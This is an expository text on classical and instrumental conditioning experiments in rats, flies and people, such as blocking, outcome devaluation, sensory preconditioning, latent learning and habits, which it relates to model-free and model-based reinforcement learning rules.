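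Pavlov noticed that dogs produce more saliva for dry food than for watery food, even when the food is some distance away. Watching the dog salivate can't show whether it expects dry food or has transferred a separate reflex for each food, because either would produce this behavior.

### Why pairing is not enough

If conditioning only transfers a reflex, its strength should depend on how often the cue and the outcome occur together. Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS in Fear Conditioning*, tested this with rats, tones and electric shocks. He measured fear by how much a tone reduced a rat's lever pressing for food. His suppression ratio divides the rate of pressing during the tone by the sum of that rate and the rate just before the tone. A ratio of 0.5 means the tone had no effect, and a ratio of 0 means the rat stopped pressing.

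In the first experiment, three groups of eight rats each heard 12 two-minute tones in every session, for five sessions:

- **Many random shocks:** 12 shocks a session, as likely at any other time as during a tone.
- **Shocks only during tones:** the same schedule without the shocks that would have come between tones, which left about 2.4 a session.
- **Few random shocks:** about 2.4 a session, at any time.

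The tone sharply reduced lever pressing in the rats that had received shocks only during tones. It had little effect on the other two groups, even though the rats given many random shocks had received as many shocks during tones as the first group.

Rescorla then took ten groups of eight rats and separately varied the chance of a shock in each two minutes with the tone and each two minutes without it. When the two chances were equal, the rats showed little or no fear of the tone, whether the chance was 0%, 10%, 20% or 40%. Otherwise, fear increased with the chance of a shock during the tone and decreased with the chance of a shock at other times. Rats with a 10% chance during the tone and none otherwise were much more afraid of the tone than rats with a 40% chance throughout, even though the first group would have received about six shocks during the 60 tones and the second about 24.

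Learning therefore depends on contingency, or how much more likely the outcome is with the cue than without it. An animal can learn about a cue that is never paired with the outcome. In an earlier experiment by Rescorla, dogs that received shocks only when the tone was absent came to treat the tone as a signal of safety.

### Kamin's blocking experiments

Leon Kamin found another case in which pairing fails to produce learning. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967), he trained rats to fear a noise, then presented the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. He then tested the light alone, measuring fear with a similar suppression ratio.

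| Group | First phase | Second phase | Ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | None | 8 trials with noise and light | 0.05 |
| Noise first | 16 trials with noise | 8 trials with noise and light | 0.45 |
| Noise afterwards | 8 trials with noise and light | 16 trials with noise | 0.25 |
| Noise only | 24 trials with noise | None | 0.44 |

Eight pairings of the light with shock normally made rats very afraid of the light. The same eight pairings had no detectable effect on rats that had already learned about the noise, since their ratio was about the same as that of rats for which the light had never been paired with shock. Kamin called this blocking. The group that had its noise training afterwards is an important control because it received the same trials in a different order and still learned something about the light.

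In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin reports that light can block noise in the same way. Increasing the number of trials with both cues from 8 to 24 did not overcome blocking. When there were only four earlier trials with the noise, blocking was partial, and the ratio for the light was 0.26.

At first Kamin suspected that the rats were too occupied with the noise to notice the light. But on the first trial with the added light, the median ratio of 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15. The light had disturbed their response to the noise before they could know whether a shock would follow. Kamin therefore considered another explanation, that the rats noticed the light but did not learn to fear it because the noise already predicted the shock perfectly.

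### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula. Each cue has an associative strength, V, and on each trial the strength of every cue present changes by

ΔV = α (λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support, ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets is a prediction error, like the one in Q-learning. All the cues share this error, so a cue gains no strength if the others already predict the outcome.

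With a learning rate of 0.3 and a maximum associative strength of 1, the strength of a noise paired with shock rises from 0 to 0.3 on the first trial, to 0.51 on the second, and to 0.97 after ten. If the experimenter then adds a light, the remaining error is only 0.03, so the light gains less than 0.01 on its first trial. It would have gained 0.3 if it had been trained without the noise.

Further trials strengthen the light only slightly, because it shares the remaining learning with the noise. With equal learning rates, the light never gets above about 0.014. If both cues had started from zero, each would have ended at about 0.5. After only four earlier trials with the noise, the light would reach 0.12, which corresponds to Kamin's partial block.

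The same rule accounts for Rescorla's contingency results if the experimental box counts as a cue. When shocks are equally likely with and without the tone, the rat receives many of them in the box while the tone is off. The box comes to predict the shocks, and this blocks learning about the tone.

Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, describe uses of the rule in areas from social psychology to colour aftereffects, and conclude that few models in experimental psychology have been as influential. The rule explains blocking without representing what the outcome is. V is a single number, and λ depends on how much learning the outcome supports, not on whether the outcome is a shock, a pellet or sugar water. A rat that follows the rule is sensitive to what each cue adds to its predictions, but it could still be learning only cached values.

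Researchers also disagree about how reliable blocking is. Kamin called the effect robust and easy to reproduce. In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rats and mice that failed to find it, although their procedures were very similar or identical to published ones. They suggested that researchers may have published their successes more often than their failures. Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that newer associative theories predict some failures. In these theories, blocking depends on whether the animal treats two cues as separate or as one new whole, which depends on how similar the cues are.

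Soto's reply is plausible, but a theory that can explain both blocking and its absence needs to predict which will occur. The failures to find blocking show at least that it is less dependable than textbooks imply. They matter less to whether animals form internal representations, because blocking was never strong evidence that they do.

### Making the food worthless after conditioning

Outcome devaluation is a more direct test. The experimenter pairs a cue with food, makes the food unattractive to the animal while the cue is absent, and then presents the cue without food. If the cue activates a representation of the food, the animal's response to the cue should drop immediately.

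In 1975, Peter Holland and Rescorla conditioned rats with a cue that predicted food, then devalued the food either by spinning the rats at high speed after they ate it or by letting them eat until they were full. The rats then responded less to the cue than rats whose food had kept its value. In 1979, Holland and Straub found that pairing the food with illness also weakened the conditioned response.

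Results from satiation alone would be weaker evidence, because a full rat might respond less to anything connected with food. Rats that have become ill or dizzy after eating are still hungry at the test, so a lack of hunger can't explain why they respond less.

A learner with only cached values fails this test for the same reason that the rat in the earlier maze kept walking to worthless pellets. On the first test trial, the learner should respond to the cue as strongly as before, and so should an animal with a transferred reflex.

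Holland and Rescorla found an exception in second-order conditioning, where a new cue is presented before one that already predicts food. Responses to the new cue did not drop when the food lost its value. The rats therefore seem to have learned something about the new cue that didn't depend on a current representation of the food. This could have been a cached value or a link between the cue and the response.

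### Pairing two neutral cues before either meets reward

In sensory preconditioning, the experimenter first pairs two neutral cues, such as a light followed by a tone, and only then pairs the tone with food. If the animal now responds to the light as though food were coming, it must have learned something from the first pairings, when neither cue had any value.

W. J. Brogden reported the effect in 1939. He presented a bell and a light together to dogs 200 times, then paired one of them with a shock to the paw until the dogs lifted the paw in response to that cue. The dogs then often lifted the paw in response to the other cue as well. Control dogs that had not experienced the bell and light together rarely did.

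Prével and Krebs (2021), in *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus*, explain why this is a problem for temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of each cue from the reward and the value of the next cue:

δ = R + γV(next cue) − V(present cue)

The value of the present cue changes by αδ, the learning rate times the error. In second-order conditioning, the tone already has value when the light first precedes it. If that value is 0.97 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.87 − 0, so at a learning rate of 0.3 the light gains 0.26 without any food. In sensory preconditioning, the tone still has no value when it follows the light. The error is 0 + 0 − 0, so the light gains nothing, however often the pairing is repeated. The tone acquires value later, but the light is absent then, so its value stays at zero.

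A model-based learner can store that the tone follows the light, even though this has no use yet. When the tone later predicts food, the learner can combine the two facts and expect food after the light. This learning has to include a link between the two events that is separate from their value, but it doesn't have to be deliberate or involve a choice of action.

### Could the light have gained value from a memory?

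Another explanation is what psychologists call mediated learning. When the tone is paired with food, it might remind the rat of the light, and the remembered light might then acquire some of the food's value. At the test, the light would already have its own cached value, so the rat would not need to infer anything.

In 1981, Holland paired a tone with food for rats, then made them ill after playing the tone without the food. The rats later ate less of the food, as if the tone had reminded them of it and they had associated the illness with that memory.

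Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested this explanation with conditioned reinforcement, by checking whether rats would work to produce the preconditioned cue. Rats will learn to press a lever for a cue that has predicted food, even if the experimenter has since devalued the food, so a cached value is normally enough to make them press.

The researchers used four sounds and varied their roles between rats. For one of the 22 rats in the main experiment, the procedure might have gone as follows:

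1. The rat heard a clicker followed by a tone 12 times, and a white noise followed by a siren 12 times.
2. Over four days, two sugar pellets followed every tone, and nothing followed the siren.
3. With the food port removed, the rat could press one lever for two seconds of the clicker and another for two seconds of the white noise.
4. In a separate session, the levers produced the tone and the siren.
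5. Finally, the researchers put the food port back and played the sounds without any pellets.

The rats pressed more for the tone than for the siren, but no more for the clicker than for the white noise. The clicker therefore seems to have had no cached value. But in the last stage the rats spent more time at the food port during the clicker than during the white noise, so they still remembered that the clicker went with the tone.

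This result could mean that a cue one step removed from food doesn't get rats to press a lever, or that rats press little in their first session with the levers. Sharpe and colleagues tested both explanations by training 15 other rats in the opposite order, pairing the tone with pellets first and the clicker with the tone afterwards. These rats pressed for the clicker about as much as for the tone. The number of pairings and the order of the tests were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from whether the tone already had value when the clicker preceded it. Temporal-difference learning predicts this difference, which also fits Holland and Rescorla's finding that second-order cues keep their effect after devaluation.

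The experiment is strong evidence against a cached value for the clicker, at least with this procedure. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out every form of mediated learning. The tone might have reminded the rat of the clicker, and the rat might have linked that memory to the pellets without giving the clicker any value. But this would still require a representation of an absent sound, so neither explanation of sensory preconditioning works for a learner that has only cached values.

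It is puzzling that the rats didn't press for the clicker if they inferred that it leads to the tone and the tone to pellets. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that a preconditioned cue may not automatically give access to the value of the food, perhaps because the rat has never experienced the cue next to anything valuable. That is hard to reconcile with evidence they cite that devaluing the food normally abolishes visits to the food port during a preconditioned cue. More simply, the rats may have had no reason to press for a signal of pellets when there was nowhere for pellets to arrive. But Sharpe and colleagues also cite studies in which inferred value did support lever pressing, so this can't be the full explanation.

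### Cues that arrive with the outcome or after it

Animals usually respond weakly to a cue that occurs at the same moment as the outcome. They may learn little about the cue, or they may learn that the two occur together and so not prepare for an outcome that is already there.

Prével and Krebs review experiments that distinguish between these possibilities. Barnet and colleagues presented a cue at the same time as an outcome, and the animals responded only weakly to the cue. They then presented a new cue just before the old one, without the outcome. The animals responded substantially to the new cue, although it had been paired only with the old one. A temporal-difference learner should respond weakly to both cues, since the new cue can gain value only from the old one.

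Animals that know the timing of these events would behave as these animals did. If the new cue comes before the old one, and the old one comes with the outcome, then the outcome should come shortly after the new cue.

A cue that comes after the outcome can become an inhibitor, which reduces the conditioned response. Barnet and Miller nevertheless found that a new cue placed before such an inhibitor produced a substantial response. Cole and Miller replicated this result when the first phase contained few or many trials, but found a weaker response when the number of trials was in between.

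Other researchers have obtained sensory preconditioning with simultaneous and backward cues. These results are hard to explain by the idea that value attaches to a remembered cue. If the old cue reminds the animal of the new one during training, the memory comes with or after the outcome, so a cached-value learner should give the remembered cue as little value as the old cue itself.

Prével and Krebs show that a simple model-based rule has trouble here too. It would calculate the value of the new cue as

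V(new cue) = V(old cue) × p(old cue follows new cue)

If the old cue has a value of 0.1 and always follows the new one, the new cue also gets a value of only 0.1. The animals' behaviour can be explained only if the prediction is based on a representation of the outcome and when it occurs, instead of on the old cue's value. Prével and Krebs acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out exactly how animals combine these times.

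### Sensory preconditioning in fruit flies

Sensory preconditioning doesn't require a large brain. In *Higher-order unimodal olfactory sensory preconditioning in Drosophila*, Martinez-Cervantes, Shah and colleagues (2022) gave fruit flies ten pairings of two odours, then shocked them during one of the odours. In a T-shaped maze, the flies then avoided the other odour in favour of a new one. Flies shocked just before the odour, instead of during it, did not learn to avoid either odour in this way.

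The flies learned the connection between the odours when the gap between them was one second, but not when it was 30 seconds or five minutes. When the researchers inhibited Rac1, a protein involved in forgetting, flies could connect odours 30 seconds apart. The researchers also recorded from a neuron whose response to an odour falls after the odour has been paired with shock. A single pairing of the two odours was enough to make the neuron's response to one odour fall after the other was paired with shock, but not enough to change the flies' behaviour. The response didn't fall if the two odours had not been paired first, so the flies were not confusing them.

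Martinez-Cervantes and colleagues describe the flies as inferring value, but leave open when the flies use the link between the two odours. The flies might remember the unshocked odour when they smell the shocked one during the shocks, or remember the shocked odour when they smell the unshocked one at the test. In the recordings, the odour that the flies later received with shocks came first in each pair. The flies could have learned that it predicted the other odour, but not the reverse, which somewhat favours remembering during the shocks. However, if associations between odours work in both directions, the order is weak evidence.

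### Two responses to the same picture

Testing only one kind of response can mislead researchers about what someone has learned. In *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans* (Pool, Pauli and colleagues, 2023), 29 people saw five pictures. Four were each usually followed by a video of either a sweet or a salty snack being delivered, on either the left or the right of the screen. The fifth was usually followed by no snack. At the end of each run, the participants ate the snacks they had earned.

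The researchers then devalued one of the snacks by letting people eat it until they no longer wanted it. In the test, black patches hid the videos so that participants could not learn anything new from them. Their pupils now responded less to pictures that predicted the unwanted snack than to pictures that predicted the other one, so the devaluation affected responses to that particular food and not just to food in general.

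But their eyes still moved towards the side where each snack would appear. Pool and colleagues found no evidence that devaluation changed this, and their data were about four times as likely if devaluation had no effect as if it had one.

The eye movements can't be attributed to cached values, because the participants had learned where the snack would appear, and an amount of reward doesn't contain that information. The experimenters had also asked them to detect the snack's location as quickly as possible, so looking there remained useful even when they no longer wanted to eat it. A response that persists after devaluation therefore isn't evidence against a representation of the outcome, although a drop would be evidence for one. In the brain scans, some regions that tracked reward prediction errors, which are usually considered model-free, were sensitive to devaluation, so the scans didn't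 fit a simple division between model-free and model-based learning either.

### Representation without reasoning

In 1988, Rescorla described conditioning as learning about the relations between events, through which an animal builds a rich representation of its world. He argued that psychologists outside the field were wrong to still think of it as the transfer of a reflex from one stimulus to another. Pairing two events is neither necessary nor sufficient for conditioning, because the learning depends on the information that one event gives about the other.

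The devaluation and preconditioning experiments support Rescorla's view better than the contingency and blocking experiments do. A rule that stores a single number for each cue can explain contingency and blocking, but it cannot explain why a response to a cue drops after the food has lost its value without the cue present, or why a response can depend on a link between two neutral sounds.

None of these experiments requires the animal to reason. If a light activates a representation of a tone, and that representation activates one of food, a rat can respond to the light without considering whether food is likely or why. This chain is a small predictive model, but it isn't planning as Bush and colleagues define it. In classical conditioning the outcome comes whatever the animal does, so the animal has no actions to compare.

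Kamin's experiments with rats provide some evidence that the process can be quite unlike reasoning. He extinguished the rats' fear of the noise by presenting it without shocks. When he did this before adding the light, the noise no longer blocked learning about the light, but when he did it after the trials with both cues, the block remained. Someone reasoning about the causes of the shocks might have concluded, once the noise proved harmless, that the light had been the real warning. Kamin's rats did not revise what they had learned in this way, although rats in later experiments with much longer extinction sometimes did.

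## Maze and lever experiments on knowledge of outcomes

In a maze or a box with a lever, unlike in classical conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's actions, so experimenters can test whether the animal knows what those actions lead to. Tolman and others at the University of California ran some of the best-known early experiments, which began without a food reward.

### Learning a maze without food

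Hugh Blodgett reported the first of these experiments in 1929. His maze had six junctions, each with one arm that led onwards and one dead end, and hungry rats ran through it once a day. One group always found food in the box at the end. Another group found the box empty for six days and food in it on the seventh. While the box was empty, these rats entered only slightly fewer dead ends as the days passed. After they first found food there, their errors dropped sharply.

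Tolman and Charles Honzik used a maze with 14 junctions in 1930, and three groups of hungry rats:

- **Always fed:** found food at the end of every run.
- **Never fed:** always found the box empty.
- **Fed late:** found food only from the 11th day.

The always-fed rats improved steadily and the never-fed rats only a little. For ten days the late-fed rats did no better than the never-fed ones. After their first meal, their average fell from roughly seven errors a run to about three on the 12th day, matching the always-fed group. Blodgett had called this latent learning, meaning learning that doesn't show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it.

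An animal that learns only from food should not improve so abruptly. In a Q-learner, ten runs without reward leave every value at zero. The first meal then raises only the value of the last correct turn, and each later run carries some of that value back one junction, so the first junction would gain nothing until the 14th fed run. Some model-free methods learn faster because they credit the whole route at once, but they too would have gained nothing from the unfed runs. They would start the 11th day at the same level as the always-fed rats on the first day, and would need as many meals to improve.

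### Small rewards in an empty maze

Critics replied that the unfed runs did bring rewards. *Tell me why*, a review of research on episodic memory, describes getting out of the maze as a small reward in itself. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed several persistent errors, including the claims that these experiments prove reinforcement is unnecessary for learning and that behavioural theories can't explain them.

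A small reward can't explain the sudden improvement by itself, because a Q-learner would still have to carry the much larger value of food back through the maze. But Clark Hull, a leading stimulus-response theorist, later proposed that the size of a reward multiplies the strength of learned responses. Suppose the relief of leaving the maze has taught a rat to pick the correct arm 55% of the time, making 6.3 errors on average over 14 junctions. If food makes all its preferences ten times stronger, a standard choice rule (softmax) raises this to 88%, or 1.7 errors, so the rat improves overnight without representing the food or the layout of the maze.

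The critics therefore have a reasonable answer to experiments with a single goal, but it works less well when there are two. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty run in a Y-shaped maze, with food in one arm and water in the other. They then made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats tended to choose the food arm and the thirsty rats the water arm. Strengthening every learned response can't explain why the two groups favored different arms.

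However, Spence and Lippitt got a different result with rats that were thirsty during training. The rats drank in one arm and passed food in the other, but did not go to the food when they were later hungry. Donald Thistlethwaite's 1951 review of latent learning experiments also found mixed results. The effect appeared in most studies that followed Blodgett's design, but was less reliable when the animals had a strong need for something else during training.

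How rats explore during the unfed period also affects their later learning. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, describe an experiment by Karn and Munn that compared two kinds of exploration. Some rats left the maze only when they reached the place where food would later appear. Others explored for as long but left from any location. The first group later learned fastest, as one would expect if leaving the maze is rewarding. But the second group still did better than rats that had not explored, so a reward for reaching the right place can't fully explain the benefit of exploration.

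Menezes and colleagues reproduced much of this pattern with a successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place after taking an action. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

Here M is the expected number of future visits to place s′, with later visits counting for less, and R is the reward there. The simulated agents explored without reward for 50 trials, and their estimates of M improved even though every R was zero. Learning that one place has food then changes the value of every action that tends to lead there. Agents whose exploration trials ended at the future goal learned faster than agents that had explored at random, been trained towards the wrong place or not explored at all.

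M depends on how the agent moved while exploring, and it sums visits over many future steps. It doesn't record which place each action leads to, so the agent can't use it to search for a new route, as it could with a map. Latent learning is good evidence that rats learn about places as well as responses, but what they learn may fall short of a map.

### The cognitive map and the sunburst maze

Tolman argued for the cognitive map in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes the view he opposed, which compared the brain to a telephone switchboard connecting incoming signals to responses. Delmore (2025) warns in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that later psychology has distorted how people read Tolman's article, which they usually take as a break with behaviourism.

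A rat with a mental map should be able to take a shortcut it has never used. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested this in 1946 with the sunburst maze. They trained 56 rats to cross a round table and follow a winding path to food. Then they blocked that path and added 18 straight ones radiating from the table. Path 6 led almost to where the food had been.

Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, report that 19 of the 53 rats that made a choice (36%) took path 6, compared with 8.3% expected by chance. But the rats all tried the old path first, and took about three and a half minutes on average to commit to a new one. The experimenters also excluded the six leftmost paths, which led away from the food, and gave any rat that took one of them a second choice.

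The best-known objection is that the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have taken path 6 by heading for the lamp, without knowing where the food was in relation to the table.

Later experiments suggest that this wasn't the explanation, at least for rats. Gentry and colleagues put the food and a light on one side of a circular table and started the training path on the other. When they blocked that path, most rats chose one next to it and walked directly away from the light. People rely on the light more. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested people in a virtual version of the maze. Without a distinctive cue near the goal, participants did not pick the corridor that led most directly to it. Those who had a fixed light took the shortcut more often than chance but were no better than the others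 at pointing to the goal.

A more serious problem is that the original result is so hard to repeat. Duvelle and Grieves collected 47 experiments from 13 studies, including the original, and classified them by the path that subjects preferred:

| Preferred path | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the old path | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| Another path with no special feature | 13% |
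| Outermost path | 6% |
| Chosen by the position of a light | 6% |

Even the few successes are weak evidence, because one comes from four blind rats and others come from people who seem to have relied on the light. Taking a shortcut also doesn't require a full map, since an animal might track its turns and distances on the way to the food and add them up to get a direction. However, this method is imprecise and should have led some of Tolman's rats to the paths beside path 6, which they rarely chose.

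The sunburst maze therefore gives little support to the idea that rats have a cognitive map. It is also a poor test of whether they lack one, because the apparatus is new and frightening to them and has few landmarks. In one replication, 53% of the rats made no final choice. Recordings of brain cells provide better evidence about cognitive maps.

### Making the lever's food worthless

In a maze, a rat's knowledge of outcomes is hard to separate from its knowledge of places. A lever separates the two because the rat has no route to learn. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the lever was available again,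 the rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others.

The free food is an important control. Both groups had been ill and had learned to dislike a food they had eaten in the box, so neither general sickness nor a dislike of the box explains the difference. The rats must have linked the lever, or pressing it, with one particular food.

Adams and Dickinson used an extinction test, in which pressing produces no food. If pressing had still produced pellets, a rat that knew nothing about the outcome could have pressed, tasted the unpleasant pellet and lowered its cached value for pressing. In extinction, neither group gets a pellet, so both have the same reason to stop, and any difference between them at the start of the test has to come from what they learned earlier. Experimenters often bring the food back afterwards to confirm that the rats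 no longer want it.

The food could still affect pressing even if the rat didn't expect pressing to produce it. For example, seeing the lever might remind the rat of pellets, and that thought might make it more or less likely to act. Ruth Colwill and Rescorla made this explanation less likely in 1985 by training rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After they devalued one food, rats in the same box did less of the action that had produced it. A general change in how the rats felt about the box would not explain why they did less of that particular action.

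Sensitivity to devaluation shows that the rat represents the outcome and doesn't rely on a cached value alone. But to pass the test, the rat needs only a link from the action to the pellet and an up-to-date value for the pellet. It doesn't have to consider a series of actions or compare several possible futures. The test also doesn't show when the rat combines the link and the value, because a Dyna learner could pass without looking ahead when it reaches the lever.

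Rats seldom stop pressing the lever altogether after the outcome is devalued. The remaining presses might come from a habit that persists alongside knowledge of the outcome, or the rat may be hoping for something better.

### Extended training and habits

Adams found in 1982 that extended training could remove the effect of food devaluation on rats' lever pressing. Rats made either 100 or 500 rewarded presses before he made the food unpleasant to some of them. Rats with 100 rewarded presses then pressed less if their food had become unpleasant, while rats with 500 pressed about as much as those whose food was still good.

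Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on the current value of its outcome, and a habit if it doesn't. In a second test, they leave the food's value unchanged but give the rat food whether or not it presses the lever. A rat that knows what its action achieves should then press less. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) includes both tests among the ways to tell goal-directed actions from habits.

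The reward schedule, as well as the number of presses, affects how soon a rat forms a habit. On a ratio schedule, food depends on how many times the rat presses, so pressing faster earns more. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns little extra. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that devaluing the food reduced pressing more after ratio training than after interval training. A rat on an interval schedule gets less evidence that its pressing affects how much it eats, which may be why it forms habits sooner.

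### Choosing between a model and cached values

Daw, Niv and Dayan explained these findings in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). They proposed that the brain has two learners, one model-based and one model-free, that it relies on whichever is more certain, and that training changes which one is more certain.

Early in training, the model-based learner makes better use of limited experience. Cached values are unreliable at first because they are built from estimates of later values, which are also unreliable. They become accurate with practice. The model-based learner also improves, but it has to take computational shortcuts when it looks ahead, and practice doesn't remove the errors these shortcuts introduce.

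If the model-based estimate always has an error of about 0.5, and the cached estimate has an error of 5 divided by the square root of the number of presses, the two errors are equal after 100 presses. If the food goes bad after 50 presses, the model-based estimate still has the smaller error, so the rat uses it and presses less. If the food goes bad after 500, the cached error is only 0.22, so the rat relies on a value it learned when the food was good.

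This account also explains why some actions stay goal-directed for longer. Going to the food tray is fewer steps from the food than pressing the lever is, so the model-based learner has less to predict and makes smaller errors. Experiments have found that visits to the tray can remain sensitive to devaluation after lever pressing no longer is.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, argue that the choice should also depend on time. In their version, the animal works out an action's value from its model only if the expected benefit of knowing that value is greater than the reward it could have earned in the meantime:

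expected benefit > average reward per second × seconds needed

Suppose the cached values are 4 for the left lever and 3 for the right, but there is a 20% chance that the left lever is really worth only 1. In that case the rat would gain 2 by switching to the right, so learning the left lever's true value is worth 0.4 on average. If thinking takes one second and the rat normally earns 0.3 a second, it should think. When more training has reduced the chance to 5%, the information is worth only 0.1 and the rat should act at once.

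The same rule predicts that a rat will keep using its model when two actions have nearly equal values, because a small error could then change which one seems better. Keramati and colleagues point out that such choices remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. They also note that rats in mazes often pause at a junction and look from one arm to the other, but do so less after extensive practice. This fits a change from slow deliberation to fast habit, though an animal might hesitate for other reasons.

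Both theories explain the main results, but they infer the cached values from behaviour that has a simpler explanation.

### Habits that contain no values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed this simpler explanation in *Habits without values* (2019). They suggest that an action becomes a habit because the animal has repeated it, whether or not it was rewarded. Each time the animal acts in some situation, the habit strength H of every available action changes by

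ΔH = α (a − H)

where a is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others, and α is a learning rate. Reward does not appear in the formula. It matters only indirectly, because a goal-directed system chooses rewarded actions and the animal therefore repeats them.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and no other action in between, the strength of pressing would reach 0.63 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 500. This could explain Adams's result without any cached estimate of the reward. The rat would keep pressing because it had pressed so often.

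If Miller and colleagues are right, insensitivity to devaluation shows only that the current value of the food isn't controlling the action. It isn't evidence that the animal uses model-free reinforcement learning. Their theory, in which habits form without values, is even further from Tolman's than Thorndike's was, since Thorndike thought that reward strengthened the response. Repetition and reward usually occur together, so the best way to separate them would be to have an animal repeat an action that earns little many times, then test whether it persists when a better action is available. The theory of cached values predicts that the animal will switch readily, while Miller and colleagues' theory predicts some persistence.

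Neither theory affects the conclusion that rats which do respond to devaluation represent the outcome.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

The evidence that long training produces habits is weaker for people than for rats. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported some in 2009. Their participants pressed buttons for snacks, either on one day or over three days, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterward, only those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack.

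In *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues then described five failures to produce habits through extended training, including an attempt to repeat this experiment. In 2022, Pool and colleagues published a larger, preregistered study from four laboratories and found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that training did produce habits in people with lower levels of one component of stress, but that finding needs replication.

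People may simply be good at remembering that they no longer want a snack, especially when they have time to think. In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues tested the effect of time by training people to press a particular key for each symbol, then changing some of the keys. When people had to answer very quickly, those with more practice were more likely to press the old key. With a little more time, they could prepare the new response instead.

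Hardwick and colleagues' result suggests that ordinary devaluation tests can miss habits in people by giving them too long to respond. Their experiment changed which key was correct rather than the value of an outcome, and a learned link between a symbol and a key would be enough to cause the errors. The result is good evidence for habits in people, but it doesn't show that those habits contain cached values.

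## Rats that seek salt they have only ever disliked

In the devaluation experiments, an experience with the food, such as eating it and becoming ill, lowered its value for the rats. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats could respond to a change in value without any such experience. They taught rats to avoid a cue for very salty water, then made them need salt for the first time. The next time the cue appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, although they had not tasted salt since the need began.

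The paper came out in *Current Biology* in early 2013, though some accounts date it to 2014. People often call the study the Dead Sea salt experiment because the water was about three times as salty as the ocean.

### A cue for disgusting water

Rats usually refuse to drink water this salty, so the researchers squirted it into their mouths through an implanted tube. They used three levers:

- **Salt lever:** it came out of the wall with a sound, and salty water followed.
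- **Sugar lever:** it came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, and sugar water followed.
- **Control lever:** nothing followed.

The liquids arrived whatever the rats did, so this was classical conditioning. The 12 rats in the behavioural experiment soon began approaching and nibbling the sugar lever, and they ignored the control lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

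After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, two drugs that mimic the signals the brain receives when the body is short of sodium. By the next day the rats had a strong appetite for salt. The researchers then presented the levers without any liquid.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. More than 80% of the rats also responded to the salt lever with tongue and paw movements that normally accompany a pleasant taste.

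Later that day, the researchers let salty water follow the lever again. The rats now seemed to like the taste, but they were no more drawn to the lever than before, so it had apparently gained its full appeal before they tasted the water again. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost much of this appeal. This drop is weaker evidence because the rats could drink a milder salt solution while they recovered.

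The sample of twelve rats was small, but the change was large and the researchers could compare each rat with its own earlier behaviour. The control lever shows that the drugs did not simply make the rats more active or more interested in levers. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made the rats more easily attracted to another metal lever.

In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after they have been active. In rats that saw the salt lever while short of sodium, Fos was 1,700% above baseline in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and more than 450% above baseline in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Salt appetite without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. But these 21 rats were divided among four conditions, and Fos can't show whether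 the activity caused the change in behaviour.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that used tones instead of levers. Once the rats were short of sodium, neurons in the ventral pallidum, another region involved in motivation, fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone. A rat can't walk up to a tone, so the firing was not just a by-product of approaching the cue.

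### Why a cached value stays negative

Suppose a learner has a cached value of −1 for the salt lever. The injections change its body but not this value, so it should still avoid the lever. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that the learning rule does not specify how to convert a value learned in one bodily state into a value for another.

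The test can't make the value positive either. The predicted reward is −1 and the learner receives nothing, so the value rises toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, it reaches −0.7 after one trial and −0.49 after two. At best, the salt lever ends up with the same neutral value as the control lever.

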